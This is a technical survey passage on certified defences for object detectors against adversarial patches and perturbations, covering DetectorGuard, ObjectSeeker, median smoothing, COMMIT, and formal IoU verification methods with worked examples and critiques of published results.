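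The second network, BagNet-33, computes each feature from a square of 33 × 33 pixels. For an image of 416 × 416 pixels, it produces a grid of 48 × 48 cells, each with a score for every class. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels can affect at most an 8 × 8 block of cells, or 64 of the 2,304. DetectorGuard replaces negative scores with zero. A patch can then erase the evidence for an object in the cells it affects, but it cannot use negative scores to cancel out the scores of other cells.

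DetectorGuard adds up the scores in a sliding window of 8 × 8 cells and marks the places where the total for some class is high enough. It discards the class, because the second network often confuses similar classes. It then erases the marks inside each of the ordinary detector's boxes, since the box accounts for them. If the remaining marks form a large cluster, the detector seems to have missed an object, and DetectorGuard raises an alert. Otherwise it outputs the ordinary detector's boxes unchanged.

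A box without any marks also stays in the output. The second network misses many objects, so removing unmarked boxes would delete correct detections and lower clean accuracy.

When the method finds unexplained marks, it can only issue an alert. The marks show roughly where something is, but not its class or edges, so the method cannot output a box. A car might respond to the alert by handing control back to the driver.

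To certify an object, Xiang and Mittal first check that DetectorGuard detects it in the clean image. For each patch position, they set every score the patch could affect to zero and check whether a cluster of marks remains inside the object's box. If one remains, then whatever the patch contains, either no output box touches the cluster, which triggers the alert, or some box touches it and therefore covers part of the object.

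The proof does not analyse NMS, because it makes no difference how the ordinary detector lost the correct box. For the same reason, the proof guarantees very little about the box that remains. In the first example of a hiding attack, box D would explain most of the object's marks, and DetectorGuard might output D without an alert. That would count as a success because the guarantee requires only some overlap with the object, whatever the box's label.

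Xiang and colleagues later tested both methods with YOLOR on the same patches, which covered 1% of the image. For a fair comparison, they used a version of ObjectSeeker that also ignores labels.

| Dataset and method | Far patch | Close patch | Patch over the object | Clean images with a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, ObjectSeeker | 61.9% | 49.8% | 21.5% | none |
| VOC, DetectorGuard | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% | 5.2% |
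| COCO, ObjectSeeker | 44.6% | 31.8% | 18.1% | none |
| COCO, DetectorGuard | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.4% |

The second network is the main limit on how many objects DetectorGuard can certify. In their own tests, Xiang and Mittal simulated a detector that makes no errors on clean images, and could still certify only 28.6% of VOC objects against far patches, compared with 24.6% using YOLOv4. Large objects did much better, with about 60% of dogs certified against close patches. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because the tests used a smaller patch and 500 images per dataset, and the two papers define far and close patches differently.

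False alerts are also a practical problem. On KITTI with YOLOR, only 0.2% of clean images caused one, but at 25 images per second that would still be one alert every 20 seconds if the images were independent. However, DetectorGuard needs only about twice the computation of an undefended detector, and with two graphics cards it runs almost as fast as one. ObjectSeeker certifies more objects than DetectorGuard only when given roughly 20 times the undefended detector's computation.

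### Certified patch defences since 2023

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes ObjectSeeker using its original results. *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision* (2025) claims that a newer detector, Ad_YOLO+, improves both provable robustness and clean accuracy and makes adaptive attacks less successful in simulated tracking. The paper reports robustness against square patches anywhere in the image as "top-1 robust provable accuracy". Top-1 accuracy normally measures how often a classifier's highest-scoring label is correct, so the result is not comparable with certified recall for boxes.

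Other work from 2025 certifies image classifiers, which assign labels to a whole image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) comes closest to detection because it handles images with several objects and certifies which classes are present. It builds on PatchCleanser, an earlier masking defence for classifiers. A certificate that a pedestrian is somewhere in the image is about as informative as an image-sized "pedestrian" box, which is the worst case that ObjectSeeker's IoA guarantee allows.

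For classifiers, *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) distinguishes certified recovery, which guarantees the correct label, from certified detection, which guarantees a warning about the patch. "Detection" here refers to detecting the patch, not to finding objects. The paper also notes that warning-based methods often have to call on a fallback system. DetectorGuard offers certified detection in this sense, while ObjectSeeker's guarantee is closer to recovery.

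Warnings have become much more reliable for classifiers. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes HiCert, a method that classifies many masked copies of an image. If a patch changes the label of the full image, the copy whose mask covers the patch is unaffected. Its label usually differs from the full image's, which triggers a warning.

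Earlier methods of this kind could certify an image only if the classifier gave every masked copy of the clean image the same label. HiCert also allows copies with a wrong label, as long as the classifier has low confidence in that label. For patches covering 2% of the image on ImageNet, a large classification dataset, it reduced the gap between clean and certified accuracy from 9.1 points to 0.1. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method may cause warnings on more clean images. A detector would need a different rule, since a mask can cover an object and make it disappear from that copy.

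*CertMask* (2025) constructs a set of masks that provably covers every patch, and the computation needed for certification grows only linearly. It assumes the patch size is known and leaves unknown sizes to future work.

Similar masks could help against patches on the object if the defender assumes a maximum patch size. In a 640 × 640 image, 324 square masks of 96 × 96 pixels, placed in steps of at most 33 pixels, are enough for at least one to cover any 64 × 64 patch completely. For the object that is 200 pixels wide and has a patch near its centre, such a mask leaves 77% of the object visible and its outline intact, whereas the best half-image mask leaves only 31% visible. If the detector still drew an exact box around the object, the IoA bound at η = 0.6 would rise from 0.186 to 0.6.

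ObjectSeeker's proof still holds under this substitution, because it requires only that some mask in the set remove the whole patch. Experiments are needed to determine whether detectors recognise enough objects with a black square in the middle. The substitution would require 324 masked copies instead of 120, and a patch only one pixel wider could lie where no mask covers it completely.

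## Certifying a smoothed detector

Median smoothing, which Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2020, defends against slight changes to every pixel, which masking cannot remove. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the whole detector, including NMS, on each copy, and outputs the median of each box coordinate. A small change to the image barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can move the median only within limits that the defender can compute.

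### Why a mean gives no useful bound

Earlier smoothing methods protected image classifiers by averaging the network's outputs over noisy copies. The same average is possible for a box coordinate. Let f(x) be the coordinate that the detector returns for image x, let G be noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel value, and let g(x) be the mean of f(x + G). If f always lies between l and u, a change δ to the image alters the quantity

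Φ⁻¹((g − l) / (u − l))

by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ. Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The number of pixels does not appear, because the noise has the same standard deviation in every direction, including the one the attacker chooses.

For a classifier, l is 0 and u is 1, and the bound is useful. For a coordinate in an image 640 pixels wide, l is still 0 but u is 640. Suppose the mean is 320 and the attacker can change the image by a distance of up to σ. The quantity above is then 0 and can move as far as −1 or 1, so the bound guarantees only that the mean stays between 640 · Φ(−1) = 102 and 640 · Φ(1) = 538.

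The range is this wide even if every noisy copy puts the edge at exactly 320, because the bound depends only on the mean and must also cover a detector that returns 0 on half of the copies and 640 on the other half. Chiang and colleagues also note that the bound is tighter near the border of the image than in the middle, so the certificate would depend on the object's position. Averaging can also combine the boxes of two different objects into one that fits neither.

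### The percentile theorem

The median depends on how closely the outputs cluster around it, and a few extreme outputs hardly affect it. Write h_p(x) for the p-th percentile of f(x + G), with p as a fraction, so that h_0.5 is the median. The theorem states that for every change δ with ‖δ‖₂ < ε,

h_a(x) ≤ h_0.5(x + δ) ≤ h_b(x), where a = Φ(−ε/σ) and b = Φ(ε/σ)

The left and right sides involve only the image x, so the defender can estimate them without constructing an attack. The limits l and u are not needed.

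The proof applies the bound on means to a quantity that can only be 0 or 1.

1. Let v be the upper limit h_b(x), and let s(x) be the share of noisy copies of x on which the coordinate is at most v. By the definition of v, s(x) is at least Φ(ε/σ).
2. This share is the mean of a quantity that is 1 when the coordinate is at most v and 0 otherwise. The bound therefore applies with l = 0 and u = 1, and Φ⁻¹(s) falls by at most ε/σ when the image changes from x to x + δ.
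3. Since Φ⁻¹(s(x)) is at least ε/σ, Φ⁻¹(s(x + δ)) is at least 0, and s(x + δ) is at least one half.
4. At least half of the noisy copies of the attacked image therefore give a coordinate of v or less, so their median is at most v.

The lower limit follows in the same way. More generally, the theorem shows that the p-th percentile of the attacked image stays between the percentiles Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ) of the original.

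### One coordinate worked through

When ε/σ = 1, a is 0.159 and b is 0.841. Suppose the left edge of a box is normally distributed across noisy copies, with a mean of 100 pixels and a standard deviation of 3. The 15.9th percentile is then 97 and the 84.1st is 103, so no permitted attack can move the median outside that range.

If 10% of the copies put the edge at 400 instead, because the detector returns another object's box, the limits become 97.2 and 104.5, almost the same as before. If 20% do, the 84.1st percentile is 400 and the certificate is useless, although the median is still close to 100. Even without an attack, the mean would be 130 in the first case and 160 in the second.

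The defender can only estimate the percentiles from a finite number of copies, so the certificate uses slightly more extreme values. With 2,000 copies, the number that fall below the true 84.1st percentile follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 1,683 and a standard deviation of 16. To be 99.999% sure of reaching that percentile, the defender sorts the 2,000 values and takes roughly the 1,750th as the upper limit. The lower limit is roughly the 250th. These are the 87.5th and 12.5th percentiles of the sample, and they widen the range in the example from 97–103 to about 96.5–103.5.

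The printed formula for the rank is off by one. It uses the probability that i copies fall below the percentile, but it should use i − 1. The effect is tiny with 2,000 copies, but the certificate is sound only with the corrected sum.

The theorem bounds the true median, but the running detector uses the median of a fresh sample, which can be slightly higher or lower. With 2,000 copies, the sample median almost certainly lies between the true 45th and 55th percentiles. Applying the theorem to those percentiles instead of the median accounts for this difference and raises the upper limit from the 84.1st percentile to the 87.0th, before the correction for sampling.

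### From a list of boxes to a fixed vector

The theorem applies to a single number, but a detector returns a list of boxes whose length and order can differ from one noisy copy to the next. Chiang and colleagues therefore write each list into a vector with a fixed number of slots. Each filled slot holds a box's four coordinates and its class number, and each empty slot holds ∞. They then smooth every number separately.

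The slots must hold the same objects in as many copies as possible. For example, an image might contain two cars with left edges at 50 and 300, and a dog with its left edge at 150. The detector finds both cars in every copy but the dog in only 30% of them. If the boxes go into the slots from left to right, the second slot holds the right-hand car in 70% of the copies and the dog in the rest. At ε/σ = 1, the limits for that slot's left edge are 150 and 300, so the certificate for the right-hand car fails.

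Using a separate bin for each class prevents this. The dog cannot push a car into another slot, and both cars in the example keep limits of zero width. The dog's slot is empty in most copies, so its median is ∞ and the smoothed detector does not output a dog. Chiang and colleagues also try binning boxes by location, using a 3 × 3 grid over the image, and by class and location together. Within each bin, they sort the boxes by confidence or by position.

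For the class label, the certificate requires the lower and upper limits to be equal, because the order of class numbers has no meaning. If person is 1, bicycle is 2 and car is 3, and 40% of the copies return person, 20% bicycle and 40% car, the median is bicycle, the least common answer. With one bin per class, every box in a bin has the same label, so the certificate only has to show that the slot stays filled.

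Taking the median of each coordinate separately can also produce a box that the detector did not return for any copy. If three equally common boxes extend from 0 to 100, from 10 to 60 and from 50 to 80, the median left edge is 10 and the median right edge is 80. The advantage that Chiang and colleagues cite, that a percentile is always a value the detector returned, therefore applies to each coordinate but not necessarily to the whole box. The certificate remains valid because it takes the lowest IoU with the ground truth over all boxes within the coordinate limits.

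### How suppression widens the limits

No step of the proof refers to NMS, so it holds for any suppression threshold. Chiang and colleagues use η = 0.4 and τ = 0.5, settings at which no box is pruning-safe. Median smoothing can still certify boxes there because it measures how often suppression goes wrong under noise, instead of assuming that an attacker can place any suppressor anywhere.

However, unstable suppression makes the outputs vary more. In the first example of a hiding attack, box A fits the object exactly at [0, 100] × [0, 100], and box D is 35 pixels further right. Suppose noise sometimes raises D's confidence above A's, so that NMS keeps D in 20% of the copies and A in the others. At ε/σ = 1, the limits are 0 and 35 for the left edge, and 100 and 135 for the right edge. The worst box within these limits is D itself, with an IoU of 0.481, so the certificate fails at τ = 0.5.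 If NMS keeps D in only 10% of the copies, both limits for each edge equal A's edge, and the certificate is as strong as it would be without D.

The paper's experiments use ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, a ratio of 1.44. The limits are therefore the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles, or roughly the 5th and 95th of the sample after the correction. If a box disappears from its slot in more than about 5% of the copies, its upper limit is ∞ and the object is not certified. A standard deviation of 0.25 is 64 brightness levels, and few detectors are that consistent on such noisy images, so Chiang and colleagues run a denoising network on each copy before the detector. The proof still holds because it treats the denoiser and detector together as one black box.

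A larger noise level σ lowers ε/σ and brings the percentiles closer to the median, but it also makes the detector's outputs less consistent. The theorem does not determine the best σ, which depends on the detector and the denoiser.

### Results on COCO

Chiang and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 COCO images, mainly with YOLOv3 and 2,000 noisy copies per image. The unsmoothed detector had an average precision of 48.66% at τ = 0.5. The table shows how the encoding affected the smoothed detector, which included the denoiser in all rows except the last.

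| Bins | Order within a bin | Average precision, no attack | Certified average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Confidence | 17.60% | 1.24% |
| None | Location | 21.51% | 1.24% |
| Location | Location | 28.90% | 2.67% |
| Class | Location | 29.75% | 3.32% |
| Location and class | Location | 32.04% | 4.18% |
| Location and class, no denoiser | Location | 9.49% | 0.44% |

Even the best version loses a third of the original detector's average precision before any attack, and its certified average precision is only 4.2%. That figure is low partly because it combines certified recall and certified precision, which peaked at 15.0% and 29.7%, respectively, across the five confidence thresholds tested. At a threshold of 0.2, the smoothed detector found 34.2% of the objects and the certificate covered 15.0%, nearly half of those found.

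Certified precision is low because it allows for every false box that an attack might add. The fixed vector limits their number. A slot that is empty even at its lower percentile stays empty under every permitted change, so only the other slots can hold boxes. An attack with a larger budget ε might fill more slots. On the first 500 images, raising ε from 0.10 to 0.50 cut certified precision from 63.1% to 15.8% and certified recall from 13.5% to 6.8%.

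More accurate detectors did not get better certificates. Mask R-CNN (51.3%) and Faster R-CNN (50.5%) were slightly more accurate than YOLOv3 before smoothing, but their certified average precision was only 1.7% and 1.5%. The paper does not explain the difference.

Chiang and colleagues also attacked the best smoothed detector and lowered its recall by just 1.1%. They conclude that the certificate probably understates the true robustness by a wide margin. The certificate may well be loose, but the attack took only 20 steps and estimated each gradient from only five noisy copies, so a stronger attack might lower recall further.

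The number of detector runs is another obstacle. Each image needs 2,000, compared with 121 for ObjectSeeker at its default settings, and the deployed system needs them to produce detections as well as to compute the certificate. *LipSSD* describes this as too slow for systems that need detections quickly.

### Rotating and moving a car

*COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2024) extended median smoothing to changes such as a car turning by a few degrees, which a Euclidean budget of 0.36 does not cover. The detectors combine a camera with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. They output a three-dimensional box with a centre, width, height, length and angle of rotation.

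The attacker chooses one number, either the angle of the car in front or its distance. COMMIT divides the range of that number into small intervals and applies the percentile theorem to each. It uses 600 intervals of 0.1° for rotations between −30° and 30°, and 500 intervals of one centimetre for distances between 10 and 15 metres.

Within an interval, let M_x be the largest Euclidean distance between the image at the reference angle and the image at any other angle, and let M_p be the same distance for the point cloud. Brightness and metres are different units, so COMMIT allows noise of different strengths, σ_x for the image and σ_p for the points. This is called anisotropic noise. The ratio ε/σ in the theorem becomes

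√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²)

The proof rescales the point cloud so that both kinds of noise have the same standard deviation, then uses the original argument. For example, if both standard deviations are 0.25, M_x is 0.15 and M_p is 0.20, the ratio is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, and the limits are again the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles. In the main experiments, Huang and colleagues used the same standard deviation for both sensors, 0.25 for rotation and 0.5 for distance.

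The certificate for the whole range is the worst result over all intervals. COMMIT uses 1,000 noisy samples per interval and divides the permitted 5% risk of error among the intervals, so the certificate holds with 95% confidence.

M_x and M_p cover infinitely many angles, but COMMIT computes them from only the ends of each interval. This is valid only if no two angles within an interval produce a larger difference than the two ends do. Huang and colleagues call this assumption hard to prove and support it with measurements. The measurements they plot for rotation cover only images, and use intervals of 0.06°, which are shorter than those in the certificate. The assumption would fail for the point cloud if a laser beam hit the edge of the car in the middle of an interval but missed it at both ends. The rotation certificate therefore depends on an assumption that the measurements make plausible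 but do not prove.

### A lower bound on three-dimensional IoU

COMMIT certifies two properties. For detection, it takes the highest confidence of any box with the car's label and shows that the median of this number stays above 0.8. The position of the box plays no part. For the other property, it computes limits for all seven numbers that describe the box and derives a lower bound on the IoU with the true box:

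1. For the shared volume, take the smallest permitted width, height and length. The vertical overlap is the lowest value that the limits on height and vertical position allow.
2. On the ground, draw a region that contains every permitted position and rotation of this smallest box. Subtract the part of the region outside the true car's outline from the area of the smallest box. The result is a lower bound on the shared ground area, and multiplying it by the vertical overlap gives the shared volume.
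3. For the combined volume, add the volumes of the true box and the largest permitted box, and subtract a lower bound on what those two share, found in the same way.
4. Divide the shared volume by the combined volume.

The second step makes the bound conservative. Suppose the true car is 4 metres long, 2 wide and 1.5 high, and the predicted box has the right size and angle but may be up to half a metre too far forward or back. The region covering all possible positions of the box then extends beyond the car by one square metre at each end. The method subtracts both areas from the box's footprint of 8 square metres, leaving 6, although a real box can stick out at only one end. The shared volume is therefore at least 9 cubic metres, and the combined volume is at most 12 + 12 − 9 = 15. This gives a lower bound of 0.6 on the ratio of shared to combined volume, compared with a true worst case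 of 0.78.

This may help to explain why certified IoU in the rotation experiments fell to zero for every model at a threshold of about 0.6.

### Results for combined sensors

Huang and colleagues trained the detectors on noisy data, then evaluated COMMIT in 62 scenes for each kind of change. All the scenes came from one map of the CARLA driving simulator, with images of 64 × 87 pixels. The table gives the share of scenes certified over the full range of angles or distances, with a confidence above 0.8 for detection and an IoU above 0.5 for position.

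| Model | Sensors | Rotation, detection | Rotation, IoU | Distance, detection | Distance, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.81% | 0.00% | 27.42% | 0.00% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.00% | 53.23% | 61.29% | 48.39% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The paper's headline figures for rotation, 100.00% for detection and 53.23% for IoU, come from different models. FocalsConv always reports a car with high confidence, but COMMIT cannot certify the position of its box in any scene. Attacks at angles of up to 30° also pushed the IoU of the smoothed FocalsConv below 0.5 in every scene, so the certificate is not the cause of this failure. CLOCs is the only model in the table with a certified IoU above zero over the full range, but COMMIT certifies its detection in only half of the scenes.

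The zeros for SECOND depend on the thresholds. With a required confidence of 0.5 instead of 0.8, its certified detection under rotation is 62.90%, close to the 67.74% for CLOCs.

Huang and colleagues conclude that combining sensors makes a detector more robust, but their results support this only for larger rotations. For angles up to 20°, COMMIT certifies the IoU of SECOND, which uses lidar alone, in all scenes, and that of CLOCs, which combines sensors, in 69.35%. At 25° and above, the figure for SECOND drops to zero and CLOCs does better.

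Smoothing can also make a detector worse. Under attacks of up to 20°, the original CLOCs kept its confidence above 0.8 in every scene, while the smoothed version did so in only half. At 30° the smoothed version did better, staying above 0.8 in 50.00% of scenes, compared with 3.23% for the original.

COMMIT needs an image and a point cloud for the car at each step of its range. A simulator can produce these but a camera on a real road cannot, so the certificates apply only to the simulated scenes. The experiments also cover only a single car in front. Huang and colleagues expect that the sorting and binning from median smoothing would extend the method to several objects.

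### Faster sampling and better denoising

The survey of certified detection in *LipSSD* (July 2026) describes only one smoothing method for detectors, median smoothing, and does not mention COMMIT. Research on smoothing has continued for classifiers, and some of it addresses the smoothed detector's two main weaknesses: the amount of computation it needs and its poor accuracy on noisy images.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying classifiers almost ten times faster than ordinary smoothing. Its method calculates how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network near the image, so it needs fewer samples. Even with a tenth of the 2,000 runs, a smoothed detector would still need more runs than ObjectSeeker. The approximation may also work poorly for a detector, because the output of NMS jumps when two boxes swap places in the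 ranking, and a linear model does not capture jumps.

Better denoising looks easier to transfer. In the COCO experiments, the denoiser raised certified average precision from 0.44% to 4.18%, a larger gain than from any choice of bins or sorting. *Beyond Classification* (2025) studies smoothing in which the denoiser is a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step. The method scales the noisy image to match the noise level at one of those steps, so an existing diffusion model can clean it without further training. A smoothed detector could use the same denoiser with no change to the percentile theorem, though a diffusion model would add computation to each of the 2,000 runs.

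## Bounding the overlap of a box from the unmodified network

Unlike smoothing, formal verification certifies the original network. It analyses the network's arithmetic for a whole set of images at once to bound every number the network outputs, then finds the lowest IoU with the object that those bounds allow. The guarantees are deterministic, but so far they cover only small detectors and images with a single object.

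### Passing intervals through a network

The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), replaces every number in the computation with a range. Suppose a layer has two inputs, x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, and computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The sum is lowest when both inputs are lowest and highest when both are highest, so h₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The difference is lowest when x₁ is at its minimum and x₂ at its maximum, so h₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5.

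Each range is exact for its own neuron, but the ranges become too wide in the next layer. If that layer computes y = h₁ − h₂, IBP puts y between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. But y always equals 2x₂, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. IBP doubles the width of the range because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although a higher x₁ raises both. The excess width can grow with every layer.

Symbolic methods such as CROWN keep each neuron as a formula in terms of earlier layers, so x₁ cancels out and the range for y is exact. They have to approximate a ReLU only when its input could be either positive or negative, and they do so by bounding it above and below with straight lines.

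If the final ranges are still too wide, a verifier can split the problem into two cases, one where a ReLU neuron's input is negative and one where it is not. The ReLU is a straight line in each case, so it needs no approximation. A verifier that keeps splitting is complete, meaning that with enough time it either proves the property or finds a counterexample, but the number of cases can double with every split.

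### The lowest IoU within coordinate limits

Suppose these methods give a range for each edge of a predicted box. The object is g = [0, 100] × [0, 100], and each predicted edge may be up to five pixels from the true one. The remaining task is to find the lowest possible IoU.

Interval arithmetic bounds each part of the IoU formula separately. The intersection is at least 90 pixels wide and 90 high, so its area is at least 8,100. The predicted box is at most 110 by 110, an area of 12,100, so the union is at most 10,000 + 12,100 − 8,100 = 14,000. This gives

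IoU ≥ 8,100 / 14,000 = 0.58

The true minimum IoU is 0.81, for the box [5, 95] × [5, 95], which has an area of 8,100 and lies inside the object. The interval bound is too low because it combines the intersection of the smallest box with the area of the largest one, and no single box has both. At τ = 0.7, the interval bound would fail to certify a box that is safe. The upper bound is also loose. It divides the largest intersection, 10,000, by the smallest union, 8,100, which gives 1.23, although IoU cannot exceed 1.

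The exact minimum takes little more work, because the IoU rises and then falls as any one edge moves. To prove this, let the right edge move rightward while the other three edges stay fixed. If the box lies entirely above, below or to the right of the object, the IoU stays at 0. Otherwise, let H be the height of the box and v the height of its overlap with the object.

1. Until the right edge reaches the object, the IoU is 0.
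2. While the right edge crosses the object, moving it by a small distance d adds vd to the intersection I and (H − v)d to the union U. The IoU rises if vU > (H − v)I. Since I = vw, where w is the width of the intersection, this condition simplifies to U > (H − v)w. It holds because the union contains the predicted box, whose area is at least Hw.
3. Once the right edge has passed the object, the intersection stays the same and the union keeps growing, so the IoU falls.

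By symmetry, the same is true of the other edges. A function that rises and then falls has its minimum over an interval at one of the ends. Starting from any permitted box, we can therefore move one edge at a time to an end of its range without raising the IoU. After four moves, every edge is at a limit, so it is enough to check the 2⁴ = 16 such boxes. In the example, their IoUs lie between 0.81 and 0.83.

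The argument assumes that the ranges for opposite edges do not overlap. If they do, the box can shrink to nothing, and the minimum is 0.

This minimum is exact for the four ranges, but the network may not be able to reach it. For example, if the network always moves the left and right edges together, it may never produce the narrow box [5, 95] × [5, 95].

### First proofs for digits and runways

*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024), later retitled *VerifIoU*, compares the interval bound (Vanilla_IoU) with the exact minimum (Optimal_IoU), and derives the 16-corner rule from partial derivatives. An existing verification tool first bounds the network's outputs, and either scheme then bounds the IoU.

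The experiments tested two small networks on about 40 images each. One finds a handwritten digit on a black background of 90 × 90 pixels, and the other finds a runway in an aerial image of 256 × 256 pixels. The runway network has three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Its layer sizes imply about 16.9 million parameters, of which 16.8 million are in the first fully connected layer.

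The table shows the share of runway boxes proved to keep an IoU of at least 0.5, with CROWN used to bound the network.

| Change to the image | Size of the change | Interval bound on IoU | Exact minimum IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on every pixel | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise on every pixel | 0.0008 | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
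| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

The paper describes a set of 40 images, but the percentages fit totals of 36 images for noise and brightness and 97 for contrast, so the contrast figures may come from different images.

The exact minimum certifies far more boxes and takes negligible time compared with bounding the network. The method used to bound the network matters just as much. At a noise level of 0.0004, the exact minimum certifies 97.2% of boxes with CROWN but only 8.3% with CROWN-IBP, a hybrid of CROWN and IBP that needs less computation. With plain IBP, no boxes were certified in any test.

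The noise budgets are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest budget in the table is a fifth of a brightness level, so changing a single pixel by one level exceeds it. Liu and colleagues use budgets of 1/255 and 2/255, which are about five and ten times as large.

Distant runways were the hardest to certify. In images from one landing approach, a brightness change of 0.002 lowered the guaranteed IoU to 0.34 for a runway far from the aircraft. Cohen and colleagues interpret this as instability in the network, but a low bound can also result from loose limits on the outputs. The same pixel error also reduces IoU more for small objects. With five pixels of uncertainty at each edge, the minimum IoU is 0.81 for a 100 × 100 pixel object but only 0.25 for a 20 × 20 pixel object.

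In a landing system, a second network would search a crop around the predicted box for the runway's corners. Cohen and colleagues suggest, as a naive estimate, that the whole system tolerates as large a perturbation as the less tolerant of the two networks. For noise, this is only 10⁻⁸, the second network's limit. The estimate is not a proof, because a change in the first network's box moves the crop, and a moved crop differs from the original by far more than 10⁻⁸.

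Their definition of stability concerns the box with the highest objectness, the network's estimate of how likely a box is to contain an object. It assumes that this box keeps the highest objectness under every permitted change. The tests do not depend on this assumption because both networks output only the four coordinates of a single box.

### Writing the IoU test as extra layers

Elboher and colleagues wanted to use an existing complete verifier, Alpha-Beta-CROWN. Such tools check conditions on a network's outputs, but IoU is not an output, and most of them do not support division by a variable. The researchers therefore rewrote the condition IoU > τ as

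z = I − τU > 0

where I and U are the areas of the intersection and the union. They added layers that compute I, U and z from the predicted coordinates, and the verifier then only has to prove that z stays positive. For the smallest box in the earlier example, z is 8,100 − 0.7 × 10,000 = 1,100 at τ = 0.7, so it passes.

The verifier has to bound products of two variables, because each area is a width times a height and both depend on the network. Elboher and colleagues describe the encoding as using only subtraction and multiplication by known numbers, but that is true only of the last step.

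The verifier first searches for an attack, then tries a quick proof with approximate bounds, and finally splits the problem into cases. To check the class label as well, it runs separate queries for the box and the label, and doubles the time limit whenever the two together are inconclusive.

The networks have the same design as those of Cohen and colleagues, with a second output for the label, and a third network detects traffic signs. Each network again predicts a single box, so no selection step is needed. The table compares the complete verifier with the two interval schemes, both combined with CROWN-IBP. Each case is one image with one noise budget, with τ = 0.5 and a five-minute time limit.

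| Method | Digits, proved safe | Digits, attack found | Digits, undecided | Runways, proved safe | Runways, attack found | Runways, undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound on IoU | 207 | 0 | 473 | 235 | 0 | 485 |
| Exact minimum IoU | 240 | 0 | 440 | 263 | 0 | 457 |
| Complete verifier | 183 | 240 | 257 | 135 | 259 | 286 |

The complete verifier's runway results add up to 680 cases, while the other methods have 720. The text gives 434 decided runway cases, which would account for the missing 40, so one of the first two runway figures in the complete verifier's row is probably 40 too low.

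Elboher and colleagues emphasise that their method decides about 70% more cases than the best interval scheme. All of that advantage comes from finding attacks, which the interval schemes do not attempt. The exact minimum proved 240 digit cases safe, compared with 183 for their method. Their verifier is complete, so it would prove those 240 cases too given unlimited time, but it left at least 57 of them undecided within the time limit. The comparison also omits plain CROWN, the strongest option in the earlier runway tests, because it did not support the noise budgets used.

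The many attacks on the runway network are unsurprising because its mean IoU on clean images is only 0.52, which leaves many images with little or no margin above τ.

The number of certified images falls quickly as τ becomes stricter. For traffic signs with a noise budget of 0.0001, the verifier certified 100 images at τ = 0.5, 84 at 0.6 and 55 at 0.7.

### Boxes built from anchors

Detectors such as SSD and YOLOv3 start from anchors, which are fixed template boxes spread over the image. The network predicts how far each object's box departs from its anchor instead of outputting the box's edges directly. In *IoUCert*, Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026) verified detectors of this kind with Venus, a complete verifier.

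Let p_x and p_w be an anchor's horizontal position and width, and let o_x and o_w be the network's outputs, called offsets. The formulas for the vertical position and height have the same form.

| Detector | Horizontal centre of the box | Width of the box |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | p_x + c₁ · o_x · p_w | p_w · exp(c₂ · o_w) |
| YOLOv2 | k · (sig(o_x) + p_x) | k · p_w · exp(o_w) |
| YOLOv3 | k · (2 sig(o_x) − 0.5 + p_x) | k · p_w · (2 sig(o_w))² |

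Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, k is the size of a grid cell in pixels, and sig(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which lies between 0 and 1. The YOLOv3 formulas come from a widely used implementation by the company Ultralytics.

Each of these formulas depends on a single offset and increases with it, so IoUCert finds the exact range of the centre or width by applying the formula to the two ends of the offset's range. For example, if a YOLOv3 anchor is 100 pixels wide and o_w lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the box is between about 90 and 110 pixels wide. A symbolic verifier would normally enclose each formula's curve between straight lines, which gives wider ranges.

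### Keeping centre and width together

Converting these ranges into ranges for the four edges, so that the 16 corners can be checked, discards information. Suppose the object is again g, the centre of the box may be up to five pixels off in each direction, and its width and height lie between 90 and 110. Each edge can then be up to ten pixels off. The worst box within those limits is [10, 90] × [10, 90], with an IoU of 0.64, but its width of 80 pixels is outside the permitted range. The lowest IoU among the permitted boxes is 0.81.

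IoUCert keeps the original limits and expresses them in terms of the left edge z₀ and the right edge z₂:

- The sum z₀ + z₂ is twice the horizontal centre, so here it lies between 90 and 110.
- The difference z₂ − z₀ is the width, so it also lies between 90 and 110.

The vertical edges have two similar limits. If we plot z₀ against z₂, the permitted pairs form a rectangle tilted by 45 degrees. The lowest or highest IoU can now also occur away from the rectangle's corners.

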